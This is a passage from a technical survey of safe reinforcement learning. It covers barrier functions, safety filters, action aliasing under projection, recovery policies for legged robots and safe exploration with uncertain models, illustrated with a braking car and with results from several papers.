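where $a_{\text{policy}}$ is the proposed action, $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state, and $a$ must be an action the system can carry out. At 34 m and 20 m/s, the car's margin is 0.67 m. The table shows the braking this problem gives when the policy proposes to cruise, and the distance at which the safeguard would first interfere with a car cruising at 20 m/s.

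| $\kappa$ | Braking at 34 m | First intervention when cruising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m/s² | 35.3 m |
| 0.5 | 5.0 m/s² | 37.3 m |
| 0.1 | 5.8 m/s² | 53.3 m |

Each step of cruising reduces the car's margin by 2 m, which determines the last column. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the car may lose that much in one step only while its margin is at least 20 m. A small $\kappa$ therefore makes the car brake earlier and gives the learner less freedom far from the obstacle.

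If the next state changes linearly with the action and the margin is linear in the state, the projection is a quadratic program, which can be solved quickly enough for each control step. The car's margin contains the square of its speed, so its projection is not a quadratic program, but with only one action variable a simple search is enough. The hard part is usually finding a valid barrier function, especially when the obstacles move.

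### Barrier functions around two learners

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) add barrier functions to two model-free learners, TRPO and DDPG. Their safeguard starts with a rough model and estimates its errors from data, so it guarantees safety with high probability rather than certainty.

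Sometimes no available action satisfies the barrier condition, for example because a motor is too weak. The optimisation therefore includes a heavily penalised slack variable $\epsilon$, which relaxes the condition to $m(s') \ge (1-\kappa)m(s) - \epsilon$. If the slack never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$, the margin never falls below $-\epsilon_{\max}/\kappa$. With a largest slack of 0.1 m and $\kappa = 0.5$, this bound is $-0.2$ m. The system may still leave the safe region, but only by a limited amount.

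In the first task, a simulated pendulum had to stay upright without tilting more than 1 radian. The safeguard's initial model had the pendulum's mass and length wrong by 40%. Both safeguarded learners stayed inside the limit throughout training, while TRPO and DDPG without a safeguard violated it severely. The safeguard held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region under the first policy, but no longer had to intervene by the last.

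In the second task, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel in congested traffic. The safeguard enforced a 2 m gap, although its model left out drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. Cheng and colleagues recorded no safety violations with barrier functions, whereas almost all trials without barrier functions had collisions, even late in training.

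DDPG failed to learn a good driving policy with or without the safeguard, but the safeguarded version never collided. TRPO learned faster and earned more reward with the safeguard than without it. Part of this advantage may come from another feature of the method: it also trained a network on the safeguard's past corrections and added the network's output to later proposed actions. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the safeguard.

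Cheng and colleagues also assumed they were given a region where the system could stay. If an engineer chooses the region badly, the learner can reach states where no correction is strong enough.

### Final performance under a safeguard

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that overriding a learner's actions need not lower the return it can finally reach, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their theorem applies to a *perfect* safeguard, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action counts as safe if every possible next state lies in the maximum feasible region.

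The main premises are:

- A perfect safeguard exists, and it does not change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the maximum feasible region.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- For the claim about convergence, the learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this kind.

Under these premises, training is safe whatever policies the learner tries, and the algorithm converges in the safe environment. If the learned policy's return there is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the same policy with the same safeguard has a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

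The proof of the last claim compares the choices available in each state. Suppose the safeguard uses projection and the car has four possible actions, two of which are unsafe. The safe actions are braking at 4 m/s², which leads to a total future reward of 7, and braking at 6 m/s², which leads to 5, if the car acts as well as it safely can afterwards.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Total future reward |
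|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Brake at 4 | 7 |
| Brake at 2 | Brake at 4 | 7 |
| Brake at 4 | Brake at 4 | 7 |
| Brake at 6 | Brake at 6 | 5 |

The best proposal earns 7, the most any safe action can earn, because the safeguard removes no safe actions and adds no new ones. With a backup policy that brakes fully, the proposals in the first two rows would earn 5, but the best proposal would still earn 7.

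In general, if $\psi(s,a)$ is the action that the safeguard executes, the best achievable return $V^*$ in the safe environment satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \sup_{a}\left\{r(s,\psi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]\right\} = \sup_{a\ \text{safe}}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]\right\},$$

where $\sup$ means the highest value the choices can reach or approach. The second expression describes the best return of a policy restricted to safe actions. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns in the two problems are equal.

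The result applies to the policy and safeguard together. In the table, three proposals earn the same reward because of action aliasing, so training does not favor braking at 4 over cruising. If the engineer removes the safeguard after training, the car may cruise into the obstacle.

### When the premises fail

A safeguard that is too strict can permanently lower the return. Suppose the designer underestimates the brakes, so the safeguard also replaces braking at 4 m/s² with braking at 6 m/s². Every row of the table then has a return of 5, and more training cannot recover the other 2. The proof still works for a smaller region in which the safeguard can keep the system, but it shows only that the learner can find the best policy within that region.

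An error in the other direction is dangerous. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car in the numerical example first brakes at about 4 m/s² and then as hard as it can. It still hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s, although the safeguard approved or chose every action. The theorem does not cover this case, because the safeguard is no longer valid.

The starting state matters for a similar reason. No safeguard can save a car that starts outside the feasible region. An engineer can choose the starting states in a simulator, but on a road the safeguard has to be active before the car gets into danger.

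Real systems also change, as brakes wear out and other drivers adapt. Even improving the safeguard violates the assumption that the environment stays constant. If the safeguard's model becomes more accurate during training, the same proposal can lead to a different action later. The convergence result, as stated, applies only once the safeguard has stopped changing.

The premise about the algorithm is also hard to satisfy. For example, proofs of convergence exist for Q-learning with a stored value for every state and action, but usually not for large neural networks. The conditions of the proof, such as trying actions often enough, must also hold in the safe environment. The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so a safeguard could slow learning greatly without contradicting it.

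### Testing the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested two safeguards in Safety Gymnasium with a simulated two-wheeled car. In the goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The car's observations had 72 dimensions in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, too many to calculate the feasible region exactly. They therefore trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimated how safe each state was.

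The value-based safeguard switched to the fallback policy when the network's estimate was too low. The rollout-based safeguard simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepted the action if the simulated car nearly stopped without a violation. A nearly stopped car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

The researchers combined both safeguards with SAC, a widely used model-free algorithm, and compared them with CPO and with SAC without a safeguard. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

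| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based safeguard | None | Equal to plain SAC on goal, highest on circle |
| SAC, value-based safeguard | Some, but fewer than both methods without a safeguard | About equal to plain SAC |
| SAC, no safeguard | Second most on goal, most on circle | Reference |
| CPO | Most on goal, second most on circle | Much lower within the same number of steps |

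With more training, CPO caught up on the goal task and reached about the level of plain SAC on the circle task.

The rollout-based safeguard also made learning substantially faster on the circle task. Fast driving near a wall often ends in a crash, and the safeguard prevented these crashes, so more of the learner's data came from useful driving. On the goal task, many direct routes were safe anyway, and the safeguard had little effect on learning speed.

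The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy. Before that, the researchers trained the safeguard's fallback policy for 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times as many as the driving policy needed on the goal task. The rollout-based safeguard also relied on a simulator that matched the car's environment. On a real robot, the safeguard's forecasts would contain errors, and a pedestrian could walk into a car that had stopped.

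For the value-based safeguard, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations, so its results show what a well-tuned threshold can achieve. Neither safeguard was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments suggest that an approximate safeguard can be permissive enough, at least on these two tasks.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, also learn a safety value and switch to a safe policy when it falls below a threshold. Discounting can make a state where a crash is unavoidable look safe, so they designed the reward for this value to prevent that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 for a crash 200 steps away counts for 13 now, and up to 87 points of reward for being safe until then could outweigh it. Their penalty therefore grows with time, to about 746 at step 200, so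 that a crash at any step counts for 100 when discounted to the start of the episode and outweighs the earlier rewards.

With exact values, a threshold of zero separates states where the system can stay safe from states where it cannot. A network learns only approximate values, so this guarantee no longer holds. Sue and colleagues recommend raising the threshold, which makes the safeguard more cautious but does not restore the guarantee. Their method also learns from episodes that end in unsafe states, so it cannot protect a system while the safeguard is still learning.

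### A safeguard that queries a simulator

The implicit safe set algorithm predicts the next state with a black-box simulator instead of equations of motion. It evaluates actions using the same kind of safety index as the safe set actor-critic, $\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^n - d^n - k\dot{d}$, and almost the same condition on the next state.

When the simulator shows that a proposed action is unsafe, the algorithm searches outwards from that action in several random directions. In each direction, it doubles its step until it reaches a safe action, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsafe action and the first safe one. It carries out the safe action it finds closest to the proposed one.

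The same search can find the car's braking rate under the stopping-distance rule. Suppose the policy proposes to cruise and the first step of the search is 1.5 m/s². The algorithm finds that 1.5 is unsafe and 4.5 is safe. It then tries 3, 3.75, 4.13, 3.94 and 4.03, and stops because the closest safe and unsafe rates are less than 0.1 apart. It returns 4.03 m/s², close to the exact answer of 3.98. This takes eight runs of the simulator, including the check of the original proposal.

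With a first step of 1 m/s², the search would have failed, because it would have tried 1, 3 and then 7 m/s², and the brakes can't deliver 7. If every direction fails, the algorithm tests a grid of actions until it finds a safe one, then searches between that action and the proposal. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that this takes a finite number of queries if a safe action exists.

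To ensure that a safe action exists, the designer has to choose the safety index carefully. If the controller can react almost instantly and $n = 1$, $k$ must be at least the highest closing speed divided by the guaranteed braking. For a closing speed of 20 m/s and braking of 6 m/s², this gives $k \ge 3.33$.

With steps of 0.1 s, the system can change noticeably before the controller reacts, as it did with the cruising car. If the index has to fall by 0.1 per step when the car drives straight at an obstacle, the rule becomes $k \ge (0.1/0.1 + 20)/6 = 3.5$. For this version, the car must also be able to accelerate at 6 m/s², and $\sigma$ must be larger than the distance the car can close in one step, here 2 m.

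An index chosen in this way can be very strict. With $k = 3.5$, a car approaching at 20 m/s must stay at least 70 m + $\sigma$ + $d_{\min}$ away, although it can stop in 33.3 m. At 5 m/s it must stay more than 17.5 m away, although it can stop in about 2 m. The index grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of speed. By the reasoning behind Oh and colleagues' theorem, such a strict index could lower the final return on tasks that require driving close to obstacles.

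In the Safety Gym tests, the algorithm had no violations and earned 95% as much reward as leading safe learning methods, with a spread of 9 percentage points.

The proof covers round robots and obstacles on a flat surface, with limits on speed, acceleration and turning. The robot must be able to produce any combination of acceleration and turning within those limits, and its present state and action must fully determine its next state. The proof also requires that at most one obstacle is dangerously close at any time. This condition often fails in traffic. A car between two lorries may have to brake for the one in front and accelerate away from the one behind at the same time, which is impossible.

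The simulator must also be accurate, and fast enough to query several times within each control step. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) adapts the search to a learned model with uncertainty estimates.

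## How a safeguard changes what the policy learns

A safeguard protects the system from a bad policy, but it also removes some of the evidence that the policy is bad. When the safeguard replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the learner observes the next state and reward that follow the safe action. Learning can therefore stall or go in the wrong direction even though nothing unsafe happens.

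### Action aliasing

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 m from an obstacle, and closest-point projection replaces anything weaker than about 4 m/s² of braking with 4 m/s². Suppose the car can also accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and that braking at 5 m/s² straight away is worth more than braking at 4 m/s², because braking at 4 m/s² uses up the whole margin and commits the car to full braking for the rest of the stop.

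| Proposed action | Executed action | Total future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | Brake at 4 | 6 |
| Cruise | Brake at 4 | 6 |
| Brake at 2 | Brake at 4 | 6 |
| Brake at 3.5 | Brake at 4 | 6 |
| Brake at 5 | Brake at 5 | 8 |

The safeguard replaces every proposal from full throttle to mild braking with the same action, so the next state and the reward are also the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this *action aliasing*. If the learner has tried only the unsafe proposals, it has no evidence that braking at 5 is better, or that braking at 3.5 is closer to the best action than full throttle is.

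Random exploration helps only if it reaches past the boundary into the safe actions. If the policy proposes cruising plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², only about one proposal in 30,000 is safe without correction. With a standard deviation of 3 m/s², about 9% are, and the learner soon finds that harder braking earns more reward.

Aliasing does not reduce reward if the correction is the best safe action. Otherwise, the theorem of Oh and colleagues still holds, but aliasing makes the best proposal harder to find.

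When an action has several components, projection hides only some of the differences between proposals. Let $\psi(s,a)$ again be the executed action, $a_b$ a point on the boundary of the safe actions, and $n$ a direction pointing straight out of the safe set at that point. If the safe set is convex, then

$$\psi(s,\ a_b + \zeta n) = a_b \quad \text{for every } \zeta > 0.$$

All proposals on this line lead to the same executed action, but moving the proposal along the boundary still changes that action. At a corner of the safe set, many directions point outwards, so all proposals within a wedge lead to the same action.

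### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

An engineer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The system behaves the same either way, but the learning algorithm receives different information.

If the safeguard belongs to the environment, the learner acts in the safe environment, which responds to the corrected action:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, \psi(s_t,a_t)), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, \psi(s_t,a_t)).$$

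Here $p$ gives the next-state probabilities and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. The critic $Q_E(s,a)$ estimates the return of a *proposed* action, and the learning algorithm needs no changes.

If the safeguard belongs to the policy, the policy's output is already safe and the environment is the original one:

$$\bar a_t = \psi(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, \bar a_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, \bar a_t).$$

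The critic $Q_P(s,\bar a)$ then estimates the return of an *executed* action. The algorithm must also differentiate through the projection to calculate how the correction changes with the proposal.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both problems. They assume that every reachable state has at least one safe action, that the safe actions form a convex set (which makes the closest one unique), and that the safeguard leaves safe actions unchanged. For any given parameters, states and rewards have the same probabilities in both problems, so the return is also the same. A better safe policy in one problem would also give a better policy in the other, because the learner could propose that policy's actions and the safeguard would leave them unchanged.

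The theorem covers the best policies but not the route to them. For a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta J_E = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q_E(s,a)\right],$$

$$\nabla_\theta J_P = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a \psi(s,a)\ \nabla_{\bar a} Q_P(s,\bar a)\right].$$

The extra factor $\nabla_a \psi$ is a matrix that describes how the executed action responds to the proposal. Suppose the car controls its braking and its steering, and the safeguard requires only that it brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes to cruise, a slightly different braking proposal changes nothing, while a different steering proposal takes full effect:

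$$\nabla_a \psi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank one instead of two. Suppose that, at the executed action, the critic's slope is 2 for harder braking and 3 for more steering. The car should brake harder, as the critic's positive slope correctly shows. But multiplying by the matrix turns $(2, 3)$ into $(0, 3)$, so the policy improves its steering and never its braking. At a corner of the safe set, the whole matrix can be zero.

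When the safeguard is part of the environment, there is no such matrix, and the information is lost in the critic instead. All aliased proposals have the same return, so an accurate critic is flat across them. Its slope for the cruising car would also be $(0, 3)$.

However, this zero depends on the critic being accurate. A neural network trained on limited data tends to smooth the kink between the flat part and the rising part, so it may give a slope of $(0.3, 3)$, which is enough to move the proposals towards safe braking. Critic errors can also make the slope point the wrong way. By contrast, the zero in $\nabla_a\psi$ follows from the geometry of the safe set, whatever the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when the safeguard is part of the policy.

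The choice between the two arrangements makes no difference for some algorithms. A2C, an actor-critic algorithm with random actions, evaluates an action using the rewards that followed it and a critic that depends only on the state. It never differentiates a critic with respect to the action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C makes exactly the same updates in both arrangements if it starts from the same parameters. Aliasing still affects it, because all the aliased proposals receive the same credit.

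### Penalties on the correction

The usual remedy with the safeguard in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

$$h = w\,\|a - \psi(s,a)\|^2,$$

where the designer chooses the weight $w$. With $w = 0.5$, the car pays 24.5 for proposing full throttle, 8 for cruising, 2 for braking at 2 m/s² and nothing for any safe action. The proposals are no longer equivalent, and the critic slopes towards the safe set.

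The penalty also changes the task. Because the critic adds up future penalties, the policy learns to stay away from states in which a correction is likely. This may be desirable on a robot, but it can reduce return if the best safe route passes close to an obstacle.

When the safeguard is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not repair the policy gradient, because the matrix $\nabla_a \psi$ still removes the same direction from it. Designers instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This *per-sample loss* bypasses the critic, so it does not account for later corrections. It can move a proposed action up to the boundary of the safe set but not into its interior.

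Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, $Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$, which estimates the total future penalty of a proposed action. The policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_P - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\right].$$

The new term does not pass through the projection, so it can change the braking proposal even where $\nabla_a\psi$ is zero. It also includes the long-term effect of corrections, as a penalty in the reward does.

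### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated tasks, using A2C and TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. In one task the learner had to stabilise a pendulum, and in another a quadrotor. In a third, a point robot had to reach a goal in a space with three obstacles, at least one of which was always in its way. In the last, the learner ran a building's battery and heat pump to save electricity while keeping the temperature close to a target.

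They trained each method seven times and tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives TD3's mean return at test time, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

| Safeguard and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no remedy | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, penalty in reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
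| Policy, no remedy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safeguarding the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs never converged. This agrees with the theory. With a remedy, at least one of the two variants of safeguarding the policy was statistically level with or better than the penalised environment on each task. But the remedies were tried with four weights and the plain methods with only one setting, and results often varied widely between runs.

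The better remedy depended on whether the best safe action was inside the safe set or on its boundary. In the two balancing tasks, the best safe action is usually inside the set, and the penalty critic worked better. In the navigation task, an obstacle blocks the direct route, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, and the simpler per-sample loss was enough.

Differentiating through the projection was also slow. Safeguarding the policy took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as much computing time as safeguarding the environment, and the quadrotor and building tasks were among the slowest. Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain safeguarded environment a strong starting point, especially where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

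A2C gave identical results in both arrangements, as expected from the proof. On the pendulum, a reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 improved its return from −177 to −25. On the navigation task, a penalty with a weight of 2 was meant to reduce corrections but raised them from 57 to 100 per episode, and the return fell from −19 to −56.

TD3 failed in a different way on the building task. With a weight of 1, the policy needed no corrections, compared with about 17 per episode for the plain policy, but the return dropped from −16.1 to −23.1. Needing few corrections therefore does not necessarily mean that a policy has learned the task well.

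### Data from two policies

Projection changes one action at a time, but a legged robot that starts to tip over needs a series of movements to regain its balance. Engineers therefore sometimes give it a separate *recovery policy*, which takes control when the robot leaves a chosen region and gives control back when the robot has returned. The recorded data then come from both policies, only one of which is learning.

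Suppose a robot takes a long stride with probability $p$ and a short stride otherwise. A short stride earns a reward of 3. After a long stride, the robot tips, the recovery policy catches it, and the episode earns 5. Without the recovery policy, the robot would fall and earn 0.

With the recovery policy, the expected return is $5p + 3(1-p)$, which rises by 2 per unit of $p$. Without it, the learner's expected return is $3(1-p)$, which falls by 3 per unit of $p$. A learner that improves the return it observes will therefore take longer strides, which increases its return only while the recovery policy is in place.

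Many methods also wrongly treat the recovery policy's steps as the learner's own. PPO makes an action more likely if the return afterwards was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, assuming that the current policy chose the action. If the recovery policy chose it, PPO still updates the learner as if the learner had. The resulting gradient is wrong even for the mixture of the two policies.

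The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the learner's probability of taking the action divided by the acting policy's probability of taking it. A deterministic recovery policy has no probability density to divide by, so the weight is undefined.

### The mixed-policy gradient

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, remove the recovery steps from part of the calculation instead of weighting them. Let $K$ be the set of steps at which the learner has control and $G(\tau)$ the return of a whole trajectory, including the steps under the recovery policy. They prove that the gradient of the mixture's expected return is

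$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[G(\tau) \sum_{t \in K} \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the learner's choices inside the region, the recovery policy's choices outside it, and the environment's responses. The proof requires that the region and the recovery policy do not depend on $\theta$. Only the learner's probabilities then depend on $\theta$, so differentiating the logarithm of the product removes the other factors and leaves one fraction for each step in $K$.

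In the stride example, the long stride contributes $p \times 5 \times \tfrac{1}{p} = 5$ and the short one contributes $(1-p) \times 3 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{1-p}\right) = -3$. The sum is 2, the correct slope for the mixture. The return of 5 reflects the recovery policy's success, although the recovery policy's individual actions don't appear in the sum.

The gradient is still not the one for the learner alone, which would be −3. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between the two returns:

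$$|J - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the learner would spend outside the region without help. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 10$, a $\beta$ of 1% allows a difference of 2,000, which is as large as any possible difference. The bound is useful mainly because it shows what makes the gap shrink: a learner that seldom leaves the region.

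### SafeExplorer's other components

SafeExplorer uses this gradient in PPO and widens the region during training. The region contains all states whose height and tilt are within a distance $d$ of a normal upright posture. At first $d$ is small, and the recovery policy steps in at a slight wobble. As $d$ steadily grows, the learner gets control of increasingly difficult states. The designer chooses the largest $d$ by hand. Unlike the feasible region, this region carries no guarantee, and the recovery policy can fail.

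The algorithm also gives the critic better targets. If a recovery succeeds after $k$ steps, the target for the state where it began is $\gamma^k$ times the estimated value of the state where the learner resumes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step recovery to a state valued at 1,000 gives a target of about 818. If the system and the recovery policy are deterministic, the only error in this target comes from the critic's estimate.

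Finally, the learner imitates the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. This provides some information on how to act outside the region, which the mixed-policy gradient lacks. Imitation also adds a deliberate bias, so the proof covers the gradient formula but not the complete algorithm.

### Falls during training

Daneshmand and colleagues used ten random seeds to train each of three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in a vertical plane, and two four-legged robots, Ant and a model of the commercial Unitree Go1. They first trained a separate recovery policy to make each robot stand up and steady itself. The table gives the average number of falls in the main training.

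| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On the three robots, PPO fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer. CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on Ant, but its reward was 1,153, compared with SafeExplorer's 2,698. On Go1, SafeExplorer had the highest reward and the fewest falls.

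These counts leave out the falls from training the recovery policies. If all of those falls are counted against one training run, the advantage over PPO drops to a factor of 21 on HalfCheetah, 2.8 on Go1 and 2 on Ant. Reusing the recovery policy for several tasks increases the advantage again.

The results also owe less to the unbiased gradient alone than its central place in the theory suggests. Several batches of runs on Ant, where the recovery policy was least reliable, compare the components:

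| Variant on Ant | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps counted as the learner's own | 1,364 | 4,505 |
| Mixed-policy gradient only | 222 | 50,011 |
| Mixed-policy gradient and imitation | 2,866 | 662 |
| Imitation, with recovery actions left in the gradient | 395 | 24,584 |
| Complete SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

On its own, the correct gradient did worse than the biased method because it discards every recovery step, leaving the learner without guidance near the edge of the region. Adding imitation improved performance, but only when combined with the correct gradient. When the researchers left the recovery policy's actions in the gradient, those actions were so improbable under the learner's policy that the updates became enormous and training usually collapsed.

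Importance sampling did not solve this problem either. Daneshmand and colleagues made the recovery policy random so they could calculate the importance weights, which they capped at 10. The Ant agent earned 793 with this method, compared with 1,325 with the mixed-policy gradient in the same setting.

Widening the region mattered most on Ant. With a small fixed region, the robot fell only four times but got a reward of 990, and with larger fixed regions it fell thousands of times. On Go1, however, a fixed region half the maximum size gave almost the same reward as the growing one with about half as many falls, so the gradual widening mainly saves the engineer from finding the right size.

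A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, the researchers varied only the recovery policy and measured how often it saved the robot from states where it would otherwise almost certainly fall. Under PPO without recovery, the robot fell 38,000 times during training. It fell about 9,600 times with a recovery policy that succeeded 97% of the time, but more than 115,000 times with policies that succeeded 72% and 58% of the time. The researchers recommend measuring the success rate before training begins.

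### Removing the safeguard after training

A policy trained under a safeguard may depend on it, like the car that keeps proposing full throttle. Correction penalties and imitation both reduce this dependence, but neither guarantees that the policy is safe without the safeguard.

The number of corrections in Markgraf and colleagues' tests gives a first indication of how a policy would behave without its safeguard. On the quadrotor task, the safeguarded policy trained with TD3 needed 194 corrections per episode without a penalty and 46 with the best penalty. Even the policy trained with that penalty would still send unsafe actions to the motors without the safeguard. On the building task, the policy that needed no corrections would have behaved identically without the safeguard in the episodes tested, but it might still propose unsafe actions from other starting states.

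Late in training, Daneshmand and colleagues repeatedly switched off the recovery policy to test how the learner acted alone. They did not update the learner on the results.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return without recovery | Steps under recovery | Falls per episode without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

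The HalfCheetah result is little evidence about the effect of removing the recovery policy, because by then the region contained every state short of a fall and the policy was already inactive. On Ant, the recovery policy had almost stopped intervening, so switching it off left the return unchanged. But the robot still fell in roughly one episode out of eight, which the return does not reflect. Go1 still relied on its recovery policy. Without it, Go1 lost 11% of its return and fell about four times in ten episodes.

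In another evaluation without recovery, SafeExplorer's Ant policies earned 3,124 with 90 falls in total, while policies trained by plain PPO earned 299 with 939 falls. Training with a recovery policy can therefore produce a policy that performs much better on its own than one trained without recovery. However, those policies still did not meet a state-wise constraint, and Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the deployed robot.

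The dependence can become strong, as it did in Walker2D. In the setting with the fewest falls, the recovery policy still controlled 27% of the steps late in training, and switching it off cut the reward from 636 to 260. Plain PPO earned 861 but fell about 38,000 times during training.

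## Learning a model while staying safe

A safeguard can permit only the actions that its model shows to be safe. If an engineer can guarantee only 6 m/s² of braking, a car travelling at 20 m/s must stay at least 33.3 m from an obstacle, even if its brakes can actually deliver 8 m/s². Better data on the brakes would shorten this distance, but an agent that must stay safe can collect data only in situations already known to be safe.

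### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

The claim by Yang and colleagues that safe exploration needs prior knowledge rests on the following reasoning:

1. Every real interaction has to satisfy the constraint, including the first one.
2. At least one state violates the constraint.
3. A learner without a model can't rule out any next state for an action it has not tried.
4. It therefore can't rule out that its first action leads to a violation.
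5. It can find out only by taking the action, and if the action is unsafe, the violation has then already happened.

A learner may get through training without a violation by luck, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. Taking one action safely doesn't help much either. Without an assumption about how states are related, a learner that has braked a car safely at 15 m/s has no basis for predicting what happens when it brakes at 16 m/s.

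The argument applies to strict constraints. A limit on expected cost leaves room for a small chance of trying an unknown action.

An agent that learns about danger by trial and error can have many accidents, even on a small task. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* tested Q-learning in a simulated task where the shortest route to the goal took eight steps. Q-learning needed about 23 episodes to find this route, and by then the agent had died 16.5 times on average. In a method that used human preferences and hypothetical queries, people in effect told the agent about dangers before it met them, and it found the route in three episodes with 0.02 deaths on average.

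Prior knowledge can take several forms. An engineer may know a *safe set*, which contains states or policies that are safe to start with. An error bound limits how far the environment can differ from a model. Under a continuity assumption, similar actions in similar states have similar results.

An agent that has only a safe set can avoid accidents by staying inside it, but it can never leave. If the agent also has an error bound, it can calculate which untried actions are safe. Continuity lets it use the results of those actions to tighten the bound elsewhere.

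### Uncertain models and feasible zones

Let $f(x,a)$ be the true next state after action $a$ in state $x$. An *uncertain model* $\hat f$ gives a set of possible next states instead of one. For example, if the car's maximum braking lies between 6 and 8 m/s², full braking for 0.1 s from 20 m/s slows it to between 19.2 and 19.4 m/s. The model doesn't assign probabilities to these states, because a strict constraint has to hold even for the least likely one.

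An uncertain model is *well-calibrated* if its sets always contain the truth:

$$f(x,a) \in \hat f(x,a) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a.$$

A *feasible zone* $Z$ is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

- Every state in the zone satisfies the constraint.
- For every pair in the zone, each possible next state also appears in the zone, with at least one action.

An agent that chooses only pairs in the zone therefore always has another permitted action, whichever possible next state occurs. If the model is well-calibrated, the agent stays safe forever.

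Zones contain actions because one action can be safe in a state where another is unsafe. For the car at 20 m/s and 34 m from the obstacle, braking at 4 m/s² belongs to the zone, but cruising does not.

These definitions also imply that a learner needs prior knowledge to know that any action is safe. A learner that knows nothing must treat every state as a possible result of every action. If its zone contained even one state-action pair, the zone would have to include every state, even those that violate the constraint. The definition rules this out, so the zone is empty and the learner has no action it knows is safe.

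### A braking test from a safe distance

Suppose the car brakes fully from 20 m/s when it is 60 m from the obstacle. This is safe because it needs at most 33.3 m to stop. The car measures a steady deceleration of 7 m/s² and stops after 28.6 m. If the engineer raises the guaranteed braking to 7 m/s², the required distance falls from 33.3 m to 28.6 m.

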